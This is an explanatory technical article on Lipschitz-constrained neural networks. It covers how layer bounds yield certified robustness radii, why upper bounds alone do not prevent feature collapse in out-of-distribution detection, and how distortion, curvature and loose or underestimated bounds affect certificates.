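# Sensitivity and smoothness in Lipschitz-constrained neural networks

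## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is built to limit how much its output can change when its input changes. If an image changes by some distance, the network's scores change by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn, who first wrote down a version of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series. Machine-learning researchers became more interested in it after 2013, when several groups found that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could change a classifier's answer. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

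Engineers mainly use a Lipschitz bound to prove that no small change to a given input can alter the prediction and, in some methods, to help detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. The bound only sets a maximum on how much the output can change, so it doesn't determine the size of the actual change (the network's sensitivity) or how abruptly the gradient changes (its smoothness).

For a function f, with distances in the ordinary Euclidean sense, the condition reads

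‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. A Lipschitz bound is any number at least as large as the constant, and it may be much larger. For example, 3x has constant 3 and sine has constant 1, but x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because it keeps getting steeper. A function is 1-Lipschitz if 1 is a Lipschitz bound for it.

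On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant of a function with a single output equals the maximum length of its gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates this standard result for neural networks. For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all first derivatives, replaces the gradient. Near a given input, the Jacobian maps a tiny sphere of input changes to a tiny ellipsoid of output changes, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the axes. The largest singular value is therefore the most that the function stretches any small step from that input, and the Lipschitz constant is the maximum of this value over all inputs. This is because a function that stretches every small step by at most L maps the straight line from x to x′ to a path at most L times as long, and the straight-line distance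 between the path's ends is no greater than its length. Networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers by zero) have kinks where no derivative exists, but the kinks fill no volume and the argument still holds.

### Why layer constants multiply

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) recall in *LiST* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. An upper bound is easy to get, though, because a network is a chain of layers. If the first layer has constant L₁ and the second L₂, two inputs at distance d are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. Repeating this argument for every layer shows that the product of the layer constants bounds the constant of the whole network.

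Most of the factors are simple. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. The bias b doesn't affect the constant because it shifts both outputs equally. ReLU has constant 1. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid has constant 1/4 and the softmax 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave 1 for each.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer keeps horizontal distances and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink every distance to a tenth. Tighter methods include LipSDP, which turns the estimate into a convex optimisation problem, and integer programming, which can find the exact constant within a neighbourhood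 of one input, but only for small networks.

Some common components need more care. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its Lipschitz bound is 1 plus the constant of g. If g is 1-Lipschitz, each block contributes a factor of 2, and twenty blocks give a bound of about a million. Standard dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its input domain is unbounded. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

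### How designers constrain the layers

Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is 1 at any depth. The simplest way is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose so that it turns towards the direction the matrix stretches most.

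Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which sets that value to 1 but can leave the others much smaller. For example, singular values of 4, 2 and 0.4 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A signal halved by each of ten successive layers shrinks about a thousandfold, and gradients shrink the same way during backpropagation. *LipSSD* (2026), a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, avoids this by using orthogonal layers, whose singular values all equal 1.

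A square weight matrix W is orthogonal when WᵀW is the identity. All its singular values are then 1, so the layer rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot manage this, since it must send some directions to zero.) There are several routes to orthogonal weights:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity pulls the weights towards orthogonality during training. This gets close without guaranteeing that the weights arrive.
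- A fixed formula can turn any unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one. If θ is a square matrix of free parameters, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal whatever θ contains.
- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices directly, so that no update leaves it.

Convolutions are harder to constrain than dense layers because the matrix that represents a convolution is very large and has a rigid structure that a naive correction would destroy.

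Residual layers can also be 1-Lipschitz by design, which avoids the factor of 2 per block. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ σ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. At any input away from a kink, its Jacobian is the identity minus (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot stretch anything. A related design, SLL, replaces the single factor 2/‖W‖² with a separate scaling for each unit. Both prevent stretching, and neither rules out shrinking.

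### From a score gap to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let M be the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, and let L be a bound for the whole score vector. If someone adds a perturbation δ to the input, the score vector changes by some vector Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winner and any rival changes by the difference of two entries of Δ. That difference is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has +1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap can shrink by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

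‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a gap of 0.7 and L = 1, it is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.35 and the runner-up rises by 0.35, which is a score change of length 0.35 × √2, or about 0.49. A cruder argument would let each of the two scores move by the full L‖δ‖, which would replace √2 with 2 and certify only 0.35. The factor is √2 because L‖δ‖ bounds the length of the whole score change, so the two scores cannot both move by that much.

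Radii like this are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.49 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by about half its range. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image can change each by a little over two of the usual 255 brightness steps.

The gap alone does not determine the radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the gap and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot an example around a single image. An ordinary ResNet-56 (a standard image classifier) had a gap of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A loose bound on the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. If the known L is ten times the true constant, the formula returns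 a tenth of the radius that the true constant would justify.

Large radii also depend on training, since a 1-Lipschitz network that classifies inputs correctly may score the correct class only slightly above the others. The usual remedy is to subtract an offset from the correct class's score inside the training loss, so that the loss becomes small only when the original score is well above the others.

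The certificate takes a single run of the network to compute, and it covers every perturbation within the radius, including those produced by future attacks. It proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labels a dog as a cat with a gap of 0.7, the same formula certifies that the label will stay "cat" for every change shorter than 0.49.

The proof also depends on software that computes L correctly. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the code for GloRo, a well-known method. Because of an error in the code, not the theorem, a model appeared to have certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of the handwritten-digit test images, even though attacks within that distance succeeded at an even higher rate.

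### Certified accuracy in 2026

The standard measure is certified accuracy at a chosen radius, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would cause an error.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to report the strongest published results for deterministic certificates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network keeps its weights orthogonal by updating them along the set of orthogonal matrices, and it replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve distances exactly. This reduces the compute needed for training enough to allow models of one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had fewer than 100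 million.

| LipNeXt model | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | At 72/255 (0.28) | At 108/255 (0.42) | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256M parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512M, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 512M, extra generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, 2B, tuned for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
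| ImageNet, 2B, tuned for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These gains are real but uneven. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the previous Lipschitz model in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy, and LipNeXt adds eight percentage points. At 36/255, the margin depends on which model LipNeXt is compared with. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images, had already reached 40.7%, and a LipNeXt model more than twenty times its size, trained without the extra images, improves on that by half a point. Increasing model size seems to improve ordinary accuracy more than certified accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images in both cases, raised ordinary accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% but certified accuracy at 108/255 only from 54.9% to 55.8%.

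The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Its certified radius grows with the noise level and with how lopsided the vote is. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists a smoothing baseline that certifies 57.0% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, slightly more than LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 0.42. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that Lipschitz networks certify larger radii. Lipschitz networks do have the advantage in computation and certainty, because smoothing needs thousands of runs or more per image and its certificates hold only with high probability.

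### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles will also assign one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number. Chiron and colleagues note that standard networks often label such inputs with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the network's training distribution.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use features instead of final scores. Features are the vector that the network's feature extractor computes from an input and passes to the last layer. One simple detector averages the feature vectors of the training images in each class, then measures the distance from a new input's features to the nearest average. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. Another detector fits a probability density to the training features, for example one Gaussian per class, and treats low density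 as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

Both scores are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and which more data could reduce. A smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has aleatoric uncertainty, because the right answer is unclear even if the network was trained on thousands of similar smudges. A good OOD score should be high for the house number and low for the smudge, as long as smudges were common in training.

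The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly drawn familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, and each result applies to a particular pair of datasets. A detector that distinguishes animals from house numbers almost perfectly may do much worse with animals of an unfamiliar species.

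If the feature extractor has a Lipschitz bound L, then by the triangle inequality the distance from an input's features to any fixed class average can change by at most L times the change in the input. A tiny disturbance therefore cannot cause these detectors to flag a familiar image as an outlier. But the bound does not keep the features of the house number away from the average for trucks.

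## What the bound leaves open about sensitivity and smoothness

A feature extractor that gives every image the same features satisfies every Lipschitz bound, because its outputs are always at distance zero from each other. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use this case to explain why an upper bound alone cannot support the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Less extreme functions can also share a bound and behave very differently. Take five functions of a single number x:

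x, 0, |x|, 0.01x and sin(kx)/k, where k is any positive number.

Their slopes lie between −1 and 1 wherever they exist, so all five functions are 1-Lipschitz. Three further quantities tell them apart:

- A lower Lipschitz bound is a positive number m such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ m‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The largest such m is the function's minimum sensitivity. If no positive m works, the minimum sensitivity is 0.
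- Distortion is the upper Lipschitz bound divided by the lower one, L/m. It can equal 1 only if the function preserves all distances up to one common scale.
- A curvature bound is a number β such that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ β‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. It limits how fast the gradient can change, and its smallest possible value is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

With the tightest possible bounds, the five functions compare as follows.

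| Function | Lipschitz constant | Minimum sensitivity | Distortion | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| absolute value of x | 1 | 0 | infinite | none exists |
| 0.01x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| sin(kx)/k | 1 | 0 | infinite | k |

Only x and 0.01x have both a Lipschitz bound and a positive lower bound, which makes them bi-Lipschitz.

### Feature collapse

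Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term for the case that matters most in detection, where an unfamiliar input gets the features of a familiar one. If a house number and a truck have identical features, no score computed from those features can separate them. A positive lower bound rules this out. With m = 0.5, for example, two images at distance 10 must have features at least 5 apart.

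Giving different inputs different features isn't enough, because those features can be almost the same. A leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, so it never maps two numbers to the same output. But with a factor of 0.01, it maps −1 and −2 to outputs only 0.01 apart. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that leaky ReLU layers with full-rank weights are always one-to-one but may be unstable when the factor is close to zero. The instability appears when recovering the input from the output. The inverse of a bi-Lipschitz function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/m, here 100, so an error of 0.01 in the output can become an error of 1 in the recovered input.

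Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, describes the same gap in networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as linked atoms. A model can give different features to any two graphs that models of its type can distinguish, yet over a sequence of such pairs, the features of the two graphs can get closer and closer together. In one test task, the nodes form a ring and the network must report, at one node, which of five labels another node carries. Standard models increasingly failed as the distance between the two nodes grew. Sverdlov points out that some standard models have the full theoretical power to distinguish graphs, so a lack of that power cannot fully explain the failures. The failures can't be attributed to closely spaced features alone either, because deep graph networks are also hard to train.

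### Why a slope of 1 is not enough

A 1-Lipschitz function can be as sensitive to small changes as the bound allows at almost every input and still map distant inputs to the same output. The absolute value, for example, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves the distance between two numbers with the same sign, but it maps both 3 and −3 to 3.

Small steps are enough to find the upper bound but not the lower one, because a path can keep its length and still fold back on itself. For example, as x goes from −3 to 3, |x| falls from 3 to 0 and returns to 3, so the output travels a distance of 6 but ends where it started.

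The same thing happens with more inputs. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that, under a mild technical condition, any two-class decision rule can be reproduced by the sign of a 1-Lipschitz function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. If the boundary between the classes is a circle of radius 1 in the plane, one such function is the distance from the centre minus 1. It gives a score of 4 to every point at distance 5 from the centre, including points on opposite sides that are 10 apart. This is harmless for classification, but the score can't tell those points apart.

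Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, study the problem in autoencoders, which compress data into a short code and reconstruct it from that code. In a toy experiment, they sampled 20 points from a V-shaped curve and trained ordinary autoencoders to compress each point to one number. Encoders with hidden layers of 2, 16 or 256 units gave overlapping codes to points from different arms of the V. Zhan and colleagues argue that constraints on the Jacobian alone do not remove this risk, since an encoder can preserve every short length and still give separate regions of the data overlapping codes.

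A useful converse holds if a smooth encoder is one-to-one on a connected data surface and has a smooth inverse. Limits on the Jacobian's singular values along the surface are then equivalent to upper and lower Lipschitz bounds. The theorem assumes the one-to-one condition, and its bounds apply to distance along the surface, which can differ greatly from straight-line distance. For example, if a strip of paper is bent into an almost closed ring, its ends are still a full strip's length apart along the paper but may be only a millimetre apart through the air. In such a case, the theorem gives no guarantee for a detector that uses straight-line distances between features.

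For a single ReLU layer, the difference between the local and the global response is limited. The layer that maps x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) preserves small distances exactly away from zero. But it maps 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only √2 apart, so its minimum sensitivity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) proves that the minimum sensitivity of a one-to-one ReLU layer of any size is at least half its smallest local stretch. However, lower bounds multiply from layer to layer just as upper bounds do, so ten layers with a lower bound of 0.71 each have a combined lower bound of only about 0.03.

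### Directions, distortion and scale

A function of two inputs can respond strongly in one direction and hardly at all in another. The linear map that sends (x, y) to (x, 0.01y) has singular values 1 and 0.01. The larger is its Lipschitz constant and the smaller is its minimum sensitivity, as Freeman and Haider recall for one-to-one linear maps. Replacing 0.01 with 0, 0.9 or 1, which gives the identity map, would leave the Lipschitz constant at 1 because it depends only on the most sensitive direction.

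Suppose that familiar inputs differ by up to 1 in x and hardly at all in y, and an unfamiliar input lies 20 units away in y. Its features are only 0.2 from those of a familiar input, closer than the features of many familiar inputs are to each other, so a detector based on feature distance will probably miss it.

Like this map, the function 0.01x has a minimum sensitivity of 0.01, but it does no such damage. It shrinks all distances a hundredfold, which preserves their order, so a detector needs only a lower alarm threshold. The two functions differ in their distortion, which is 1 for 0.01x and 100 for the two-dimensional map.

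A high lower bound therefore means little on its own. Multiplying all features by ten raises the lower bound tenfold, but also multiplies the upper bound and every feature distance by ten. In the example above, the unfamiliar input would then be 2 away from a familiar one, while familiar inputs would differ by up to 10. The ranking of the inputs, and so the AUROC, would not change. Zhan and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed a training penalty for pairs of inputs whose codes are too close together. The encoder could bring the penalty to zero by enlarging all its codes, so they added a second penalty for distances that grow. Béthune and colleagues note that classifiers can be rescaled too, since dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes exactly the same decisions.

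Unlike the lower bound, the distortion D = L/m constrains how pairs of inputs rank by feature distance. If one pair of inputs is more than D times as far apart as another pair, its features must also be farther apart. If the two input distances are d₁ and d₂, the features of the first pair are at least md₁ apart and those of the second are at most Ld₂ apart, and md₁ is greater than Ld₂ exactly when d₁/d₂ is greater than D.

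This gives a guarantee for a detector that measures the distance from a new input's features to those of the nearest training example. If every familiar input is within distance s of some training example, and every unfamiliar input is at least r from all of them, the detector separates the two groups perfectly whenever r/s exceeds the distortion D. If D is 100, the guarantee requires r to be more than 100 times s. Detection may still work when this condition fails, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

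The guarantee does not apply to detectors that use class averages. An average of feature vectors need not be the feature vector of any image, so a lower bound does not prevent an unfamiliar input from being mapped close to it. If the training features of a class form a ring, their average lies in the empty center, and an unfamiliar input can be mapped there even when the distortion is 1.

Published figures for distortion need careful reading. If the only known upper bound is 1, a lower bound of m guarantees a distortion of at most 1/m. For the function 0.01x, this bound is 100, although the true distortion is 1. Zhan and colleagues use a lower bound of 1/κ and an upper bound of κ, which permits a distortion of κ², so κ = 10 allows a distortion of 100.

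### Curvature under a fixed bound

The function sin(kx)/k has slope cos(kx), which never exceeds 1 in size, and second derivative −k sin(kx), which reaches k. Increasing k makes the curvature as large as desired without changing the Lipschitz constant. At k = 1,000, the function's values stay within 0.001 of zero, but its slope changes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003.

Such swings matter because they make the gradient a poor predictor of how the output will change. For a small step δ from x, a curvature bound β limits the error of the gradient's prediction to at most β‖δ‖²/2. At x = 0 and k = 1,000, the slope is 1, which predicts that a step of 0.01 will raise the output by 0.01, but the output falls by about 0.0005. A Lipschitz bound of 1 allows this because it guarantees only that the output changes by at most 0.01 in either direction. The gradient can therefore mislead a gradient-based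 attack, and a curvature-based certificate lacks the curvature bound it needs.

The absolute value function has no finite curvature bound, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 between inputs on either side of zero, however close they are. Ordinary ReLU networks have similar kinks. A low curvature bound does not imply sensitivity, because the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 both have a curvature bound of 0, but only f changes with its input.

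### How authors use the two words

In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020), Rosca, Weber and colleagues call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". Two of its meanings are especially easy to confuse. In optimisation theory, a smooth function has a gradient that changes slowly. In work on uncertainty, the word usually refers to the Lipschitz bound itself, which limits how fast the output changes. The functions x and sin(1000x)/1000 have the same Lipschitz constant, so they are equally smooth in the second sense, but sin(1000x)/1000 is far less smooth in the first because its gradient changes rapidly.

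*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) uses smoothness in both senses. It defines a γ-smooth function as one whose gradient has Lipschitz bound γ, but it also describes bi-Lipschitz functions as combining high sensitivity with high smoothness, where smoothness means the upper bound on the output.

In mathematical analysis, smoothness can also mean the number of continuous derivatives a function has. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this definition but choose the Lipschitz condition instead, because having derivatives does not make distances between features correspond to distances between inputs. Having derivatives does not limit curvature either, since sin(kx)/k has derivatives of every order for every k, while its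 maximum curvature grows with k.

"Sensitivity" also has two uses. In work on robustness, it often means the size of the local response, which researchers want to keep low. Rosca and colleagues cite studies that measure it by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and link it to robustness. In work on detection, it means a response that does not fall too low. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) write in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the lower bound of the two-sided Lipschitz condition ensures sensitivity and the upper bound ensures smoothness. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid the ambiguity by using the terms maximal and minimal sensitivity.

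The second use grew out of the first. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace penalties on the Jacobian back to Drucker and Le Cun, who in 1992 pushed the Jacobian towards zero so that networks would generalise better. Later researchers did the same to make networks more robust. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wanted a response neither too high nor too low, so they penalised gradients that were shorter or longer than a target length.

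They also acknowledged that a penalty on the length of a gradient has no effect on directions at right angles to it, so collapse remains mathematically possible. The Frobenius norm can also fail to detect collapse. The map from (x, y) to (x, 0.01y) shrinks one direction a hundredfold, but its Frobenius norm is about 1.00005, which gives almost no indication of that shrinkage.

### Which distance?

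Each of these quantities depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. For example, the distortion of the absolute value drops from infinity to 1 if x and −x count as the same input. Researchers treat them this way in phase retrieval, a problem in electron microscopy and other kinds of imaging that Freeman and Haider discuss. The instruments record only the magnitude of a measurement, so the data don't determine the overall sign of the signal. A natural distance between {x, −x} and {y, −y} is the smaller of |x − y| and |x + y|. This always equals the difference between |x| and |y|, so the absolute value preserves every distance.

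Distortion also depends on the units of each input. If y is a length in centimetres, the map from (x, y) to (x, 0.01y) has a distortion of 100. If the same length is recorded in metres, the map leaves every point where it is and has a distortion of 1. Rescaling all inputs by the same factor does not affect distortion, but it changes what a fixed Lipschitz bound permits. Rosca and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. With a Lipschitz bound of 1 it fitted the data poorly, and it did much better when they either raised the bound to 10 or scaled up the points' coordinates.

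Sometimes no network of a given type can have a positive lower bound for the distance that seems natural. Message-passing networks, the standard type of graph network, cannot distinguish certain pairs of different graphs, so any distance that separates those pairs forces the minimum sensitivity to 0. Sverdlov therefore uses distances that are zero for exactly those pairs. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) proves a related result for networks that process a set of points through the distances between them. These networks have a Lipschitz bound when two point sets are compared using only those pairwise distances, so they cannot have a positive lower bound for a second distance between point sets.

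Two such distances can differ. For example, if three points lie in a line, each 1 away from the next, moving the middle point sideways by 0.01 changes its distance to each neighbour by only 0.00005. The ratio of the movement to this change grows without limit as the movement shrinks.

No continuous function can map the whole space of 3,072 pixel values one-to-one into a space with fewer dimensions. An extractor with fewer features than pixel values can therefore have a positive lower bound only on a restricted set of images, such as a surface that contains the training data. Unfamiliar images may lie off that surface, where the bound does not apply.

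Rosca and colleagues call the usual Euclidean distance between pixel values notorious for not being meaningful for images. If a 32-by-32 colour image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The two images are then √3072, or about 55, apart, the largest distance possible at this size, yet a person would describe both in the same words. Painting six more pixels white can turn a white "1" on a black background into a "7". This changes 18 colour values, for a distance of √18, or about 4.2. An extractor with a distortion of 1 would therefore place the two striped images about thirteen times as far apart as the two digits.

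*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) responds by stating the bi-Lipschitz requirement in terms of semantic distance, the difference in what two inputs mean. This distance is closer to what a detector needs, but there is no agreed formula for it. The paper proposes checking the requirement by withholding some data from training and seeing whether the features of the withheld data collapse.

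Even someone who knows what the inputs mean may need to know what the detector is for. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both usually lie within a few units of zero. Apart from occasional noise, the correct label depends only on the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂. If the network then receives the input (1, 1000), the right response depends on what the numbers represent, which the training data don't show. If they are medical measurements, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the detector should flag it. If x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it.

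## How much of the permitted sensitivity a network uses

A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 may have a slope far below 1 at every input. Sometimes the bound is much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The activations can also shrink the gradient, and the training loss may get close to zero while the slope is still far below the bound.

### Loose layer products

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two neurons. The first computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes z = ReLU(−1000y). Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the product of the constants is one million. But y is never negative, so z is 0 for every x, and the true constant of the two neurons together is 0. Scaling the weights down until the product is 1 would still leave the output at zero.

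Biases can also make the product of the layer norms overestimate a network's sensitivity. The function sin(x) + sin(x + b) has a slope of up to 2 when b = 0, but it is zero everywhere when b = π. The weights don't depend on b, so the product is 2 in both cases. LipSDP and related methods ignore biases too, so they give both functions the same bound.

The product also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Suppose one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias shrink by a factor of 1,000 and its outgoing weights grow by the same factor. The network computes the same function, but the norm of the second weight matrix can grow almost a thousandfold, while the norm of the first barely changes because it also depends on the other neurons. Kuang and colleagues searched for better scalings in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their search took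 31 seconds and lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 without changing any output. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming, reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

The remedy keeps the simple product and changes the network so that the product is a tighter bound. Each neuron outputs the pair (cos x, sin x) instead of a ReLU. The two slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add to 1, so this activation never shrinks a small step. It also makes biases unnecessary in the hidden layers, because sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x. In the example with b = π, the total weights on cos x and sin x are both zero, so the product is zero as well.

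A penalty then pushes the product towards the target during training. A large network can usually represent nearly the same function with many sets of weights, and the penalty favours those with a small product. For a chain of square linear layers that must together compute the identity, Kuang and colleagues prove that the smallest possible product is 1, the true constant, and that the layers reach it exactly when each of them stretches all directions equally.

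The results are promising, but the experiments are small. On MNIST, the new network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten target bounds, which ranged from 10 to 100, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound, so the lower training loss made little practical difference. The advantage was clearer for autoencoders with a Lipschitz bound of 1, measured in a norm that each network learned. The new network's reconstruction error on the training images was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method. The competing designs did about as well as PCA or worse.

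However, the cosine–sine activation does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity. It preserves the size of small input changes, but it gives the same output for x and x + 2π, so it does not preserve all distances.

A network that uses only half of its permitted slope can fail to fit a function that its Lipschitz bound allows. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained networks to fit the line y = 50x under different Lipschitz bounds. A network that could use all of its permitted slope would fit the line at a bound of 50. With spectral normalisation, the error reached zero only at a bound of about 100, so the network was using about half of its permitted slope. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's bi-Lipschitz architecture, which controls the whole network instead of each layer, fit the line at a bound of 50.

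Such a factor can arise in a small ReLU network. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two hidden neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1 reproduce x exactly. Both weight vectors have length √2, so the product of their lengths is 2, although the network's slope is 1.

In ordinary networks, the gap can be enormous. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared two estimates of the Lipschitz constant in networks trained without any constraint. The upper estimate is the product of the layer constants. The lower estimate is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at any of the sampled training inputs. (They call it a lower Lipschitz bound, but it has nothing to do with minimum sensitivity.)

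For a small network with three classes, the lower estimate of the steepest slope was 135.8 and the upper one 389.1. The network had only two inputs, so the slope could also be checked at a million points spread densely over the whole input square. The steepest slope found was 144.2, close to the lower estimate. The network was steepest near its decision boundary, and some training points lay there too, so the training points alone gave a good estimate.

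For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower estimates were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The input space of such a network is too large to search completely, so Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images where a smaller network, ResNet18, was steepest and blended them with one another. The slopes at the blends were higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of 2. This suggests that the lower estimate is much closer to the truth for realistic images. That estimate still cannot support a certificate, because there may be a steeper point between the samples.

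Constrained training may avoid gaps this large. Kuang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with GloRo in which the product bound became tight once training acted to reduce it.

### Estimates that are too low

A loose bound wastes sensitivity but leaves certificates valid, whereas the underestimates that power iteration gives when it stops early can make them false.

For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and a starting vector that points equally in the two corresponding directions, one round of power iteration estimates the largest singular value as 0.962. A second round gives 0.971. If spectral normalisation divides the matrix by 0.962, the layer's true constant is 1.04 instead of 1. For twenty such layers, the product of the constants is about 2.2, so certificates that assume a constant of 1 could be more than twice as large as they should be.

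Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the constant from above, such as Gram iteration, which uses the fact that a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its largest singular value. The method repeatedly squares the matrix WᵀW so that the largest singular value dominates, computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the matching root. In the same example, the successive estimates are 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01, so stopping early gives a smaller certificate that is still valid.

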